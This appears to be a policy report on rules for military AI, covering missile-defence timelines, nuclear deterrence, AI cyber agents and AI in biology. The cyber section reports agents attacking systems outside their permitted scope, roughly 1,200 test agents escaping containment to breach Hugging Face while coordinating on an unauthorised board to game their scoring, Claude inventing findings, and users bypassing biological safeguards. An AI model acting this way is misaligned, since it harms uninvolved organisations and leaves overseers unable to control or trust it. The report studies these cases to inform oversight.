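An intercontinental ballistic missile flies in three phases. Its engines burn for three to five minutes (the boost phase), then its warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes and falls through the atmosphere in less than a minute. The boost phase appeals to defenders because a burning missile is bright and has usually not yet released its warhead or decoys.

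The time left for a human decision is the latest useful moment of interception, minus the time at which the defenders know where to aim, minus the interceptor's flight time. The American Physical Society calculated the first two of these times for models of two North Korean missiles. Its *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) is the source of the figures in the table, except those in the last three rows.

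| Seconds | Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) |
|---|---|---|
| Engines burn out | 289 after launch | 170 after launch |
| Sensors detect the launch | 45 after launch | 30 after launch |
| Tracking shows where to aim | 65 after launch | 45 after launch |
| Latest interception that protects the continental United States | 260 after launch | 145 after launch |
| Available for decision and flight | 195 | 100 |
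| Flight from 500 km away | 125 | 125 |
| Left for a person to approve | 70 | None; 25 too late |

The flight time assumes that the interceptor accelerates steadily to 5 kilometres a second over 50 seconds, covering 125 kilometres, and then covers the other 375 kilometres at that speed in 75 seconds. The calculation ignores gravity and air resistance, which would slow the interceptor. The interception must come well before the missile's engines burn out, because the missile may be fast enough to reach an American city even before burnout.

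A trained officer could approve a shot in seventy seconds, but the defence would rarely have that long. North Korean air defences would keep ships and drones at least 100 kilometres from the coast, while the missile flies inland. The American Physical Society found that an interceptor launched from that distance could catch a Hwasong-15 heading for Boston only if it were launched with no decision time. A missile heading for Los Angeles would leave some time to decide. A Hwasong-18 heading for Boston would be out of reach from any safe position, even with an instant decision.

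AI might help by working out the missile's path sooner. That step takes 20 seconds for the Hwasong-15 and 15 for the Hwasong-18, so halving it would save ten seconds at most. The physicists accept that machine learning could bring improvements but say nobody has quantified them. Williams and Dahlgren (2022) mapped how much of North America a defence could cover with response delays of 75, 50 and 30 seconds.

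### The price of thirty seconds

Interceptors in orbit avoid the problem of safe positions, but each one spends most of its time over the wrong part of the Earth. The defence therefore needs a great many, and more still if a person is to have time to decide. The American Physical Society estimated how many:

| Attack | Interceptors with no decision time | With 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
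| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Four Hwasong-15s at once | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s at once | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s at once | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These estimates assume that Alaska and the northern cities are undefended, which moves the deadline for intercepting the Hwasong-18 to 165 seconds. An interceptor fired at 45 seconds then has 120 seconds to reach it. Losing 30 of those seconds shortens the interceptor's reach by about a third, because it flies slowly at first. The area it can guard is proportional to the square of its reach, so that area shrinks to about four-ninths and the defence needs about 2.25 times as many interceptors.

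Defending against ten Hwasong-15 missiles requires 1,500 more interceptors if the system pauses 30 seconds for a human decision. Those interceptors would cost about $29 billion to $49 billion at prices from a 2012 study. Cheaper commercial launches could cut that cost by a factor of ten or more, but a programme that must prove its interceptors are affordable will still be under pressure to drop the pause.

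A person could still decide in advance when to allow automatic fire. A commander might switch it on for six hours because satellites had shown crews fuelling missiles, and switch it off when the fuelling stopped. That would be a real human judgement, but it would cover a period and a region rather than a particular launch. If North Korea launched a satellite during those six hours, the system would have to distinguish it from a missile attack by itself.

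The case for automatic fire is much weaker once a missile's engines have burnt out, because the missile then coasts for 20 to 30 minutes, which gives officers time to approve an engagement. In this phase, AI would be most useful for telling warheads from decoys. In an attack with hundreds of missiles, officers could approve a plan but not each shot. Guetlein's case for machine speed is therefore strongest for interceptors designed to hit missiles while their engines are still burning, which do not yet exist.

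### Would a rival fear for its deterrent?

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Many states protect it by hiding missiles on lorries or in submarines. AI could weaken that protection by searching satellite images and sonar recordings faster than analysts can, or by predicting where a launcher will go next.

Suppose a state has 100 mobile missiles and an attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each one. If the chances are independent, about five missiles will survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. Five nuclear warheads are enough to deter almost anyone. But if the attacker also has a shield that can stop a handful of missiles, the survivors may no longer be enough. A shield that would be useless against 100 missiles at once could therefore still make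 the state fear losing its deterrent.

The missiles' owner might respond by building more of them, letting local commanders fire them, or launching on the first warning of an attack. In a crisis, it might fire first for fear of losing them. The American Physical Society notes that defences protect people only when they are nearly perfect, but affect an arms race immediately. It also warns that orbital interceptors meant to stop North Korean missiles would threaten China's nuclear forces.

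"Left of launch" attacks, which use bombs, jamming or malicious code to disable a missile before it takes off, raise the same fear. In 2017 the New York Times reported that President Obama had ordered cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme, though outside experts disputed whether they had caused any of its failed tests. A state that finds an intruder in its launch network cannot easily tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing to disable its missiles. If it suspects the second, it has reason to fear losing the missiles if it waits.

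Sceptics reply that finding the missiles is still very hard. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 20 kilometres during the half-hour flight of an intercontinental missile, so it could be anywhere drivable within a circle of about 1,250 square kilometres. Tunnels, nets and inflatable decoys cost far less than the satellites used to look for launchers. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks, and a survey for the US Air Force could not confirm that they had destroyed any.

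Sensors are much better now. In June 2025 Israel claimed to have destroyed about half of Iran's launchers in 12 days, but Israeli aircraft controlled the sky, and Iran was still firing on the last morning. Searching for launchers in Russia or China would be far harder.

Technical studies disagree about the longer term. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that precise weapons and better sensors were already making nuclear forces much easier to destroy. In 2020 Roger Bradbury and colleagues at the Australian National University judged that the oceans would likely become transparent by the 2050s, leaving submarines unable to hide. They relied on structured expert judgement, not sea trials. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn concluded in a 2018 RAND Corporation report that rivals' beliefs about AI could matter as much as its actual capabilities.

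Large, dispersed arsenals are probably safe from a disarming strike for now, but a small force like North Korea's is more exposed. Danger remains because each government has to guess what its enemy's secret software can find. Missile defences could calm a crisis, because a president who expected to survive an attack would have less reason to launch on warning. But a rival would see those defences as cover for a first strike, and no public rule limits the use of AI to look for the rival's missiles.

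### The four tests

| Use | Does a rule name it? | Could someone check the condition? | Does it bind the users? | Does an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed uncrewed aircraft | Yes | Partly; "appropriate" human judgment is undefined | Yes, in US forces | Partly |
| Unarmed satellites that track or dodge | No | No | No | No |
| Missile defence of ships and bases | Yes, in an exemption | Partly; a person must supervise | Yes, in US forces | Partly |
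| Orbital interceptors | Only as autonomous weapons in general | No rule on switching to automatic fire | Yes, in US forces | Partly |
| Searching for a rival's nuclear forces | No | No | No | No |

"Partly" in the last column refers mostly to the Pentagon's independent operational test office (DOT&E). In its fiscal 2025 report, the office credits the Missile Defense Agency with four significant new capabilities, including a radar in Alaska that helps to distinguish warheads from decoys. It also says better test ranges are needed. Golden Dome's automatic mode is intended for an attack with hundreds of missiles in the air at once. No range could stage that, so testers would have to rely on simulations. The simulations could show how often the software wasted interceptors on decoys, but only for the kinds of decoy that somebody had thought to include.

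## Which rules cover AI agents in military cyber operations, and is wider use justified?

The United States has no publicly known rule written specifically for AI agents in military cyber operations. An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. US law determines who may order a cyber operation and when Congress must be told, and these rules are the same whether a person or an agent does the work. Wider use is justified for defending the Pentagon's own networks and finding flaws in its own software. The case for letting agents move through other people's networks by themselves is much weaker. In tests and in real incidents, agents have attacked systems that their operators had not authorised them to attack.

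### Who may authorise an operation

A classified 2012 directive from President Obama required several agencies to approve significant cyber operations, according to former officials cited by the Congressional Research Service. In 2018, President Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which is also classified. CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon* quotes a 2020 speech by Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's top lawyer, who said NSPM-13 delegated "well-defined authorities" to the Secretary of Defense for time-sensitive operations. The Secretary can therefore approve some operations without further White House approval.

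The Biden administration revised the memorandum but kept much of the delegation. In November 2022 an official told CyberScoop that the new version would require the Pentagon to send the White House details of its plans well in advance and would let other agencies formally object. It is unclear which version applies now. An August 2026 law firm alert, *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, still treats NSPM-13 as the source of the Pentagon's approval process, and no successor is publicly known.

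Supporters of delegation argue that cyber operations depend on speed. In CyberScoop's *State to gain more ability to monitor DOD cyber ops*, Gary Corn, a former general counsel of Cyber Command, the US military's cyber force, credited NSPM-13 with much of the command's success. This argument is about which official decides. If an agent picks the next network to enter, no official has made that choice, and no public text shows whether the Secretary may leave it to software.

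Congress has set few limits of its own. *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, Section 394 in the U.S. Code, requires the Secretary of Defense to conduct cyber operations "when appropriately authorized", including in secret and outside war, but does not define "appropriately". It also classes secret military cyber operations as "traditional military activity", which exempts them from the rules for covert action, such as the requirement for a written finding by the president.

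That exemption covers only operations that the president or the Secretary authorised. If an agent entered a system nobody had sent it to, a lawyer could argue that the exemption no longer applied. The unplanned entry would probably not count as covert action either. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* explains that covert action is meant to influence conditions abroad, and nobody would have intended the entry to have any effect.

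Defending the government's own systems raises fewer of these problems. In June 2026 Trump signed NSPM-12, on protecting national security systems. It gave the National Security Agency the power to issue emergency directives, according to Norris's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*.

### Who must be told

Section 395 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10* requires the Secretary to notify Congress in writing within 48 hours of a "sensitive military cyber operation". The notice goes to the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers. An operation is sensitive if it meets three conditions:

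- US armed forces carry it out;
- they intend it to have a cyber effect on a terrorist group, or on a country with which the United States is not in publicly acknowledged hostilities;
- the Pentagon rates at least one of its risks as medium or high, it results in medium or high collateral effects, or the Secretary decides that it qualifies.

The risks include harm to bystanders, political retaliation and unwanted detection. Covert actions are exempt, as are training exercises to which the affected countries have consented.

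Section 396 separately requires the Secretary to report the use of a cyber weapon within 48 hours if a military department has approved it as a weapon under international law. The Secretary must also brief the same committees every quarter on all military cyber operations, so they should eventually learn about even those that are not sensitive.

Ali (2019) argued in *The Bloody Nose* that section 395 would not change the oversight of operations that prepare for a later attack. Congress rewrote the definition of a sensitive military cyber operation in January 2021, the last amendment listed in the U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military cyber operations*. The definition still depends on an intended effect. Exploring networks for a later attack is work that commanders might give to an AI agent first.

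### Weapons policy, the law of war and UN norms

The Department of Defense exempts cyber capabilities from Directive 3000.09, so the directive requires senior review of an autonomous drone that can bomb a power station but not of a cyber agent that can shut one down. It is not publicly known whether the overdue update will keep that exemption. CSIS wants the directive to cover any software agent whose actions can lead to "a kill or to destruction". That would include some cyber agents, but only if the department also removed or narrowed the exemption.

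The law of armed conflict applies regardless of the tool used, and Pentagon policy accepts that the law's principles cover cyber operations. Forces must distinguish military targets from civilian ones, take feasible precautions, and avoid attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive. Lawyers disagree about how these rules apply to computers. Many would not call an operation that only deletes data an "attack", so the strictest rules would not apply to it.

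Outside war, the UN Charter bans the use of force, but most cyber operations fall below that level. Governments disagree about when those operations are unlawful. France holds that an intrusion with effects on its territory can violate its sovereignty. Britain has denied that sovereignty is a separate rule that an intrusion could break. The United States says some intrusions without consent may be unlawful, but has not clearly said which.

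The UN norms of state behaviour in cyberspace were meant to limit harmful cyber operations. Experts from 20 governments agreed on eleven norms in 2015, and the General Assembly endorsed them. Under these norms, states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure that serves the public, attack the emergency teams that repair networks, or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. The norms are voluntary and do not mention AI. Words such as "intentionally" and "knowingly" are also hard to apply when an AI agent causes damage nobody wanted.

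### What the White House and Cyber Command want from agents

The White House published a seven-page cyber strategy on 6 March 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy for America and Related Executive Order* (2026), the administration promises a more aggressive posture and faster adoption of AI for network defence, and gives priority to agents that can "autonomously detect and disrupt foreign threats" (Mayer Brown's paraphrase). "Disrupt" could mean blocking an intruder at the edge of a US network or disabling the intruder's computers abroad.

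General Joshua Rudd, who leads Cyber Command, told senators that the strategy "affords additional operational latitude". *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (Rudd, 2026) lists collection, detection, exploitation, manoeuvre, and command and control as areas where the command is using AI. Exploitation and manoeuvre can take place inside someone else's network. Rudd added that many of the pilot projects are already "having operational impacts". His account of AI covers funding, organisation and results, but sets no limits on what an agent may do.

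The nearest thing to a limit comes from the Pentagon's head of cyber policy. In *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton*, Sutton (2026) expects AI to automate tasks "in lower risk areas", which would free people for specialised work. This division is sensible, but she does not define lower risk, and her statement to Congress does not bind the force. She was preparing a new Pentagon cyber strategy, which could settle the question.

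### An agent in the wrong network

Suppose the Secretary approves an operation against a naval supply depot in a country that is not at war with the United States. Cyber Command gives an agent access to the depot's network and tells it to disable the software that schedules deliveries. The depot rents some of its computing from a company in a neutral state. The agent follows the connection, treats the company's server as part of the depot, and shuts it down. A hospital that uses the same server loses its appointment system for nine hours. The Americans find out three days later, when somebody reads the agent's records.

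The Secretary authorised an attack on the depot, but nobody authorised one on the company. Under the usual rules of state responsibility, the United States is still responsible for the attack on the company, because a state answers for its armed forces even when they exceed their orders. Responsibility within the military is harder to assign. The commander might blame the engineers who tested the agent, and the engineers might blame the planner who described the target too loosely.

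Whether Congress must hear quickly depends on details that have little to do with the hospital.

| Version of the case | Notice to Congress within 48 hours? |
|---|---|
| As described | Yes, if the Pentagon rates the harm as medium or high |
| The agent copies the company's files but damages nothing | Only if the operation was already sensitive |
| The hospital loses service, but the United States is in an acknowledged war with the depot's country | Not under section 395; under section 396 only if lawyers had approved the agent as a weapon |
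| The agent was only ever meant to collect information, and damages nothing | Probably not, because nobody intended a cyber effect |

Section 395's definition depends on which country the Americans meant to affect. In the third version, once they are openly fighting that country, harm to a neutral hospital does not bring the operation within the definition. The 48-hour deadline also runs from the operation rather than its discovery, so in this case it would have passed before anyone knew there was something to report.

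Sections 394 to 396 do not require anyone to notify the neutral state, the company or the hospital. Offensive operations often use private infrastructure in foreign countries, and the original NSPM-13 largely stopped the State Department from informing those countries, according to CyberScoop. The concessions CyberScoop reported in 2022 concerned consultation within the US government. Notifying the neutral state would reveal the operation, but without notice, its investigators could end up looking for an enemy that does not exist.

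Private companies face a clearer public rule. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) brings them into operations against foreign criminal gangs. Help Net Security's *White House authorizes private US companies to hack foreign criminal networks* (2026) explains that each operation needs written approval from officials, who cannot approve one likely to kill or seriously injure anyone. A company that hits an American's system by mistake must stop and report it immediately. No equivalent public rule for military agents is known. But the requirement to stop protects only American people and systems, so it would not have helped the hospital.

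If the order listed the permitted networks, the agent's action breached it. The neutral state could also claim a violation of its sovereignty, which France would be more likely to accept than the United Kingdom. The UN norm on critical infrastructure probably does not apply, because it covers intentional damage. Directive 3000.09 does not apply, so the agent's operators might have broken no American rule if the order covered the depot's network "and supporting systems".

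### The case for wider use

Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025 and expects more in 2026, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). The Congressional Research Service counted 133 teams in the command's main cyber force in 2024. Split equally, the 2025 missions would come to about 60 per team, or more than one a week. Rudd considers the force too small for the threats it faces.

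The argument from speed is strongest for defence. An agent that detects spreading malware can isolate an infected computer in seconds, whereas a person must first read the alert. If the agent is wrong, an office loses the use of a computer for an afternoon, and the network's owner can reconnect it. Mistakes are more serious on a network carrying missile warnings, so an agent there should probably get human approval before disconnecting anything.

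Agents can also find flaws in software before attackers do. *What Trump's Frontier Models EO & AI National Security Memo Mean* (DeCesare, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at this that the company limited access to it through a programme for defenders. But defenders benefit only if somebody fixes the flaws, and a government may prefer to keep some for its own attacks. The United States has had a formal process for making that choice since before these models existed, but officials who weigh flaws one by one would struggle if agents found thousands.

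Sutton's main argument to Congress was that countries that adopt AI quickly will gain an advantage over "fast followers". She cited a February 2026 Google report that hostile groups were using its Gemini model at every stage of their operations. The report shows that rivals use AI, but not that they let it choose targets.

The best-documented case of a rival using agents suggests that they still needed human involvement, at least at the time. In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, and that a few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people stepped in at four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented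 them, so the attackers had to check its results. Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published few verifiable technical details.

If the account is right, the attackers gained most of the speed of using an agent while still making the main decisions themselves. A Cyber Command team could do the same by letting an agent work inside an approved network and requiring a person to approve each new network. Waiting for approval might take minutes or hours, which matters little in an operation that took months to prepare. The delay would matter more if the team were chasing an attacker from server to server, which is the best argument for giving agents some freedom outside American networks.

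### What agents have done in tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs agents on "ranges", simulated networks that the agents try to take over. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on an imitation company. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The institute estimated that the full attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

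*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May the institute had tested a newer version, which succeeded in six of ten attempts. It also completed three of ten attempts on a second range, an imitation industrial plant that no model had completed before. With only ten attempts per version, the increase from three successes to six on the first range could easily be luck, but the first success on the second range is harder to attribute to luck.

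These results measure ability, but whether an agent stays within its permitted scope matters more for deciding how much freedom to give it. In simulations the institute published in September, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its permitted scope, in 29.2% of runs, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

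The figures count only completed attacks, so the rise may not mean that the newer model was more inclined to leave its scope. The older model may have tried as often and failed more. This is little comfort to a commander, since under either explanation better agents do more damage when they leave their scope.

OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. That makes the test unrealistic for the public version of the model, but a military that wanted an agent for offensive operations would need those filters off too.

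### What agents have done in real networks

The closest real event to the depot case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating the cyber skills of a large group of agents. The agents were supposed to stay in a closed test environment, but between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

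METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to work out how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

If a military operation had followed the same timetable, the 48-hour deadline would have expired on 15 July, five days before the operator knew that its agents were involved. The number of agents also matters, because a human on the loop could plausibly supervise one agent but could not follow 1,200 agents writing to each other.

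Anthropic disclosed a different kind of failure the same month. Its models had breached three real organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Human error caused the boundary to fail, and a military order can contain the same kind of error. For example, an address might belong to the depot when planners write the list but to somebody else by the time the agent uses it.

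### Civilian harm and misread intent

Cyber weapons spread to civilian computers before AI agents existed, as NotPetya did in 2017. Careful design can limit the harm. The Stuxnet malware, reportedly built by the United States and Israel, reached computers in many countries but damaged only equipment matching the Iranian centrifuges it was meant to sabotage. Lawyers can review such a program in advance because its instructions are fixed. An agent works out many of its steps as it goes, so lawyers can review its limits and test results but not what it will do.

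An intrusion can also cause a crisis without damaging anything, because the victim usually cannot tell what it is for, as with an intruder in a missile-launch network. Sutton describes Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure as preparation for a future conflict, not ordinary spying. If an American AI agent strayed into a Chinese power company's network, Beijing could reasonably conclude the same. The United States could explain that it was a mistake, perhaps through the AI-incident channel the two countries announced in September, but Beijing might doubt this because an attacker would say the same thing.

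Most cyber operations have not led to war, and research suggests some reasons. In survey experiments that Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider published in 2019, Americans were less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack than for a bombing with the same effects. Governments can also ignore or deny an intrusion, which is difficult with an air strike.

Nuclear networks are a special case because a state may fear losing its ability to retaliate. James Acton warned in 2018 that satellites and communication links often serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An agent exploring an enemy's air-defence network could reach one of these shared systems without being told to target nuclear forces. The defenders might interpret the intrusion as the start of an attack on their deterrent. No known public American rule forbids cyber operations against a rival's nuclear command systems.

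In a 2023 study, Schneider and colleagues used a war game with 580 players to test how people behave in this situation. Players who learned that their own nuclear command was vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons, but they were more inclined to delegate launch authority or automate it. The greater danger came from players who had a way into the enemy's system, because overconfidence in it encouraged them to attack the enemy's nuclear forces. The game did not involve AI agents, but agents that find ways into networks more often would tempt more governments to attack and make more of them fear that their own nuclear command is vulnerable.

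### What laboratory tests leave open

Nobody outside the government knows how often military agents leave their scope. Public tests could overstate the problem, because Cyber Command can build technical barriers around an agent, train it for one task and have experienced operators watch it. They could also understate it, because the institute's ranges in April had no defenders trying to stop the agent. A real enemy would fight back, and could plant false information to lure the agent into a neutral country's network.

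Even a low rate would matter at Cyber Command's scale. If agents took part in all 8,000 missions and strayed in one in a thousand, there would be eight incidents a year. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in a thousand, testers would need to run about 3,000 realistic missions in a row without an incident. They would then have to repeat much of the work for the next model, which might arrive within months.

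Tests of defensive agents are easier to interpret. The Pentagon owns the networks they defend, so testers can copy those networks, stage attacks and count how often an agent disconnects the wrong machine. An agent without access to outside networks is also far less likely to harm outsiders. Until comparable evidence exists for offensive agents, requiring a person to approve each new network is a modest burden, though the safeguard depends on that person knowing who owns the network.

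### The four tests

Offensive agents do badly on the first test. Sections 394 to 396 cover cyber operations in general, and Directive 3000.09 explicitly excludes autonomous cyber capabilities. The March strategy mentions agents, but it encourages their use. NSPM-11's loose controllability requirement presumably applies to offensive agents too.

Someone could check whether the 48-hour deadline was met. An inspector could also check whether an agent stayed within a list of permitted networks by comparing the list with the agent's records. Such lists probably exist in classified orders, but no public rule requires one for an agent or specifies what must happen when an agent enters a network that is not on it.

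American statutes bind the Secretary, and an operator who ignores an order can be punished. The UN norms are not legally binding, so a neutral state whose hospital lost its appointments would have to rely on diplomacy.

Congress provides the main outside check, through the notices and the quarterly briefings. Both depend on the Pentagon discovering what its agents did, and the 48-hour notice often also depends on the Pentagon's own rating of the harm. No public rule gives the committees automatic access to an agent's records. The incident-reporting programme in the House's defence bill could help if it covered cyber agents and counted excursions that caused no damage, which are the most likely to go unreported.

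## What may armed forces do with AI in biology, and where do the rules stop?

Armed forces may use AI for vaccines, detectors and other protective work, but no official in a state that has joined the Biological Weapons Convention can lawfully approve a biological weapon. By contrast, a military may attack an enemy's computers with the right approval. The rules on biology are weakest at the design stage. US policy restricts work on certain dangerous organisms but mostly does not restrict the software that could design them, and no international inspector can check what a military laboratory does with that software. The case for wider use of AI is strong for detecting disease, making medicines and tracing attacks, but much weaker for designing hypothetical threats to study them.

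### What Article I forbids

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It has 189 members, according to the UN disarmament office's *Biological Weapons Convention*. Under Article I, reproduced in UNRCPD's *Biological Weapons*, states may never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes.

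Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention names no technology. It covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it applies equally to an organism designed by AI and one found in soil. Whether an agent is allowed depends on its purpose and quantity. A laboratory can justify keeping a few vials to test a vaccine, but it could hardly justify a tonne. ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* therefore describes the ban as "not absolute".

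This scheme is hard to apply to a computer file. A file has no quantity, and there is no agent to keep until somebody makes what the file describes. A government that used software to design a weapon would still be developing one, which Article I forbids, but an accuser would have to prove what the design was for. Article I also does not list research among the activities it bans, and governments have never agreed where research ends and development begins.

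Article I separately bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. Switzerland reserved the right to decide for itself which items this covered, and the United States objected. The United States holds that the ban covers items whose design shows that they could have no other use or were intended for hostile use. The ICRC comments that few items would meet those criteria.

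The United States later faced the same problem. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live germs, to learn how well the original would work. Officials called the project defensive, but some arms control specialists thought it broke the convention because the part of Article I on delivery devices contains no exception for protective work.

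### A ban without inspectors

The convention has no body to inspect laboratories or confirm compliance. Members are supposed to exchange information every year about their laboratories and defence programmes as a confidence-building measure (a voluntary step that reduces the risk of misunderstanding), but many don't. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia filed such a complaint in 2022 about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation, and the United States could have vetoed it anyway.

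The Soviet Union showed how much a member of the Biological Weapons Convention could hide. In 1979 an accidental release from a military plant killed dozens of people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* recounts how investigators later mapped where the victims had been and found a line running downwind from the plant. Confirming the cause took more than a decade, even though people had died and other governments were already suspicious. Weapons work done secretly on a computer would leave much less evidence.

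### The US criminal statute

The convention requires each member to enforce the ban at home. Congress did so in the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, now section 175 of the federal criminal code. Anyone who knowingly develops, produces, acquires or possesses a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon" can go to prison for life. So can anyone who knowingly helps a foreign state or an organisation do so. Attempts, threats and conspiracies are also crimes.

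A lesser offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison, covers knowingly possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that the circumstances do not reasonably justify. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the accused wanted a weapon. The peaceful purposes that justify possession include "bona fide research", a phrase that does not appear in Article I.

Section 175 has no exemption for soldiers or officials, so a military scientist needs a protective or other peaceful purpose like everyone else. But the section covers physical agents, toxins and delivery systems, not designs for them. Prosecutors could use a design as evidence of an attempt or a conspiracy if they could also show what its author meant to do. Without that evidence, possessing the file is probably not a crime under this section, even if the organism it describes would be very dangerous.

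### One tool, three users

Suppose a biological design tool predicts how well an existing vaccine would protect people against altered versions of an imaginary virus. A scientist runs it overnight and gets a ranked list of 200 versions that the vaccine might not stop.

A vaccine team would use the list to make the next vaccine broader. A military threat-assessment team would use it to decide whether the doses in the national stockpile are still good enough, and might ask to make a few of the versions to test the prediction. A weapons programme would want the same list for the opposite reason. All three would run the same software on similar computers and hire the same sort of biologist.

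An outsider could look for later signs that would be suspicious, such as mass-producing a pathogen without any plan to vaccinate people, or working on ways to disperse it. Those signs appear only after the design work is over, and a state that kept its designs for a future war might never show them. Secrecy doesn't prove that a state is developing a weapon, because a defence laboratory has an honest reason to hide which versions of a pathogen its vaccine can't stop.

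Anthropic had the same difficulty, despite having far more access than a foreign government. In September 2026 it reported that some users had bypassed the biological safeguards on its models. Although the company could examine how they had used the models, it described them as "working scientists" and did not assert that they intended harm, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). Fakti.bg's *The New Danger* adds that the company thought such research could serve medical prevention or military ends.

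### US research policy since 2024

In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a policy on dual-use research, meaning research whose results can be used both to protect and to harm. The policy required federally funded scientists and their institutions to identify risky experiments and submit them for review. In April 2025 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) asked Congress to extend this kind of oversight to purely computational research and to the private sector.

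On 5 May 2025, a day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety and security of biological research. It suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. It also ordered replacements, which arrived late, for the 2024 policy and a separate framework on synthetic DNA.

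| Instrument | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework for screening synthetic DNA orders | April 2024 | Replaced in November 2026 |
| Policy on dual-use research | May 2024 | Replaced in July 2026 |
| Executive Order 14292 | 5 May 2025 | In force |
| Policy on high-risk life sciences research | 20 July 2026 | In force; agencies' guidance due by 16 January 2027 |
| Policy on screening synthetic DNA orders | 5 November 2026 | Taking effect in stages until October 2027 |

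The July policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Work counts as dangerous if it is likely enough to produce one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful, and could have serious consequences for society. Research that only potentially fits this description can go ahead after review by a panel outside the project. The policy also bars funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern".

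The policy binds every federal agency that conducts or funds life sciences research, including the Pentagon. Countermeasures against biological weapons remain lawful. Agency heads may ask for a faster review of work that is "critical to national security" if they judge that its benefits exceed its risks, but the policy includes no way to skip the review.

Most AI design work is outside these restrictions. The U.S. Government states that the policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even research that designs new forms of biological agents, unless a country, institution or person "of concern" takes part. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make a dangerous agent from such research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House chose to monitor AI in biology through an interagency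 group and did not ban its use in hazardous projects.

If a university team with a Pentagon grant only produces the list of 200 versions from the earlier example, the policy does not prohibit the work. If the team proposes to make ten of them, its lead scientist must declare in writing whether the work could be dangerous. A committee of at least five experts at the university then weighs the risks and benefits with her. If the Pentagon is still interested, the outside panel gets the full assessment and should give its recommendation within 90 days. If the work turns dangerous after approval, she must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. She could lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years if she fails to recognise and report the danger.

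All of this depends on people recognising dangerous research. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who wanted tighter rules feared the vague wording would cause confusion. The agencies' guidance may clear some of this up. The executive order's suspension still applies to potentially dangerous work until an agency has issued its guidance and the review system exists.

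### Screening DNA orders

Biologists often order DNA from companies that make it, or make it themselves on a benchtop machine. Screening means checking who the customer is and whether the sequence could be dangerous. Screening is a natural checkpoint for AI-designed biology because a design can do no harm until somebody builds it.

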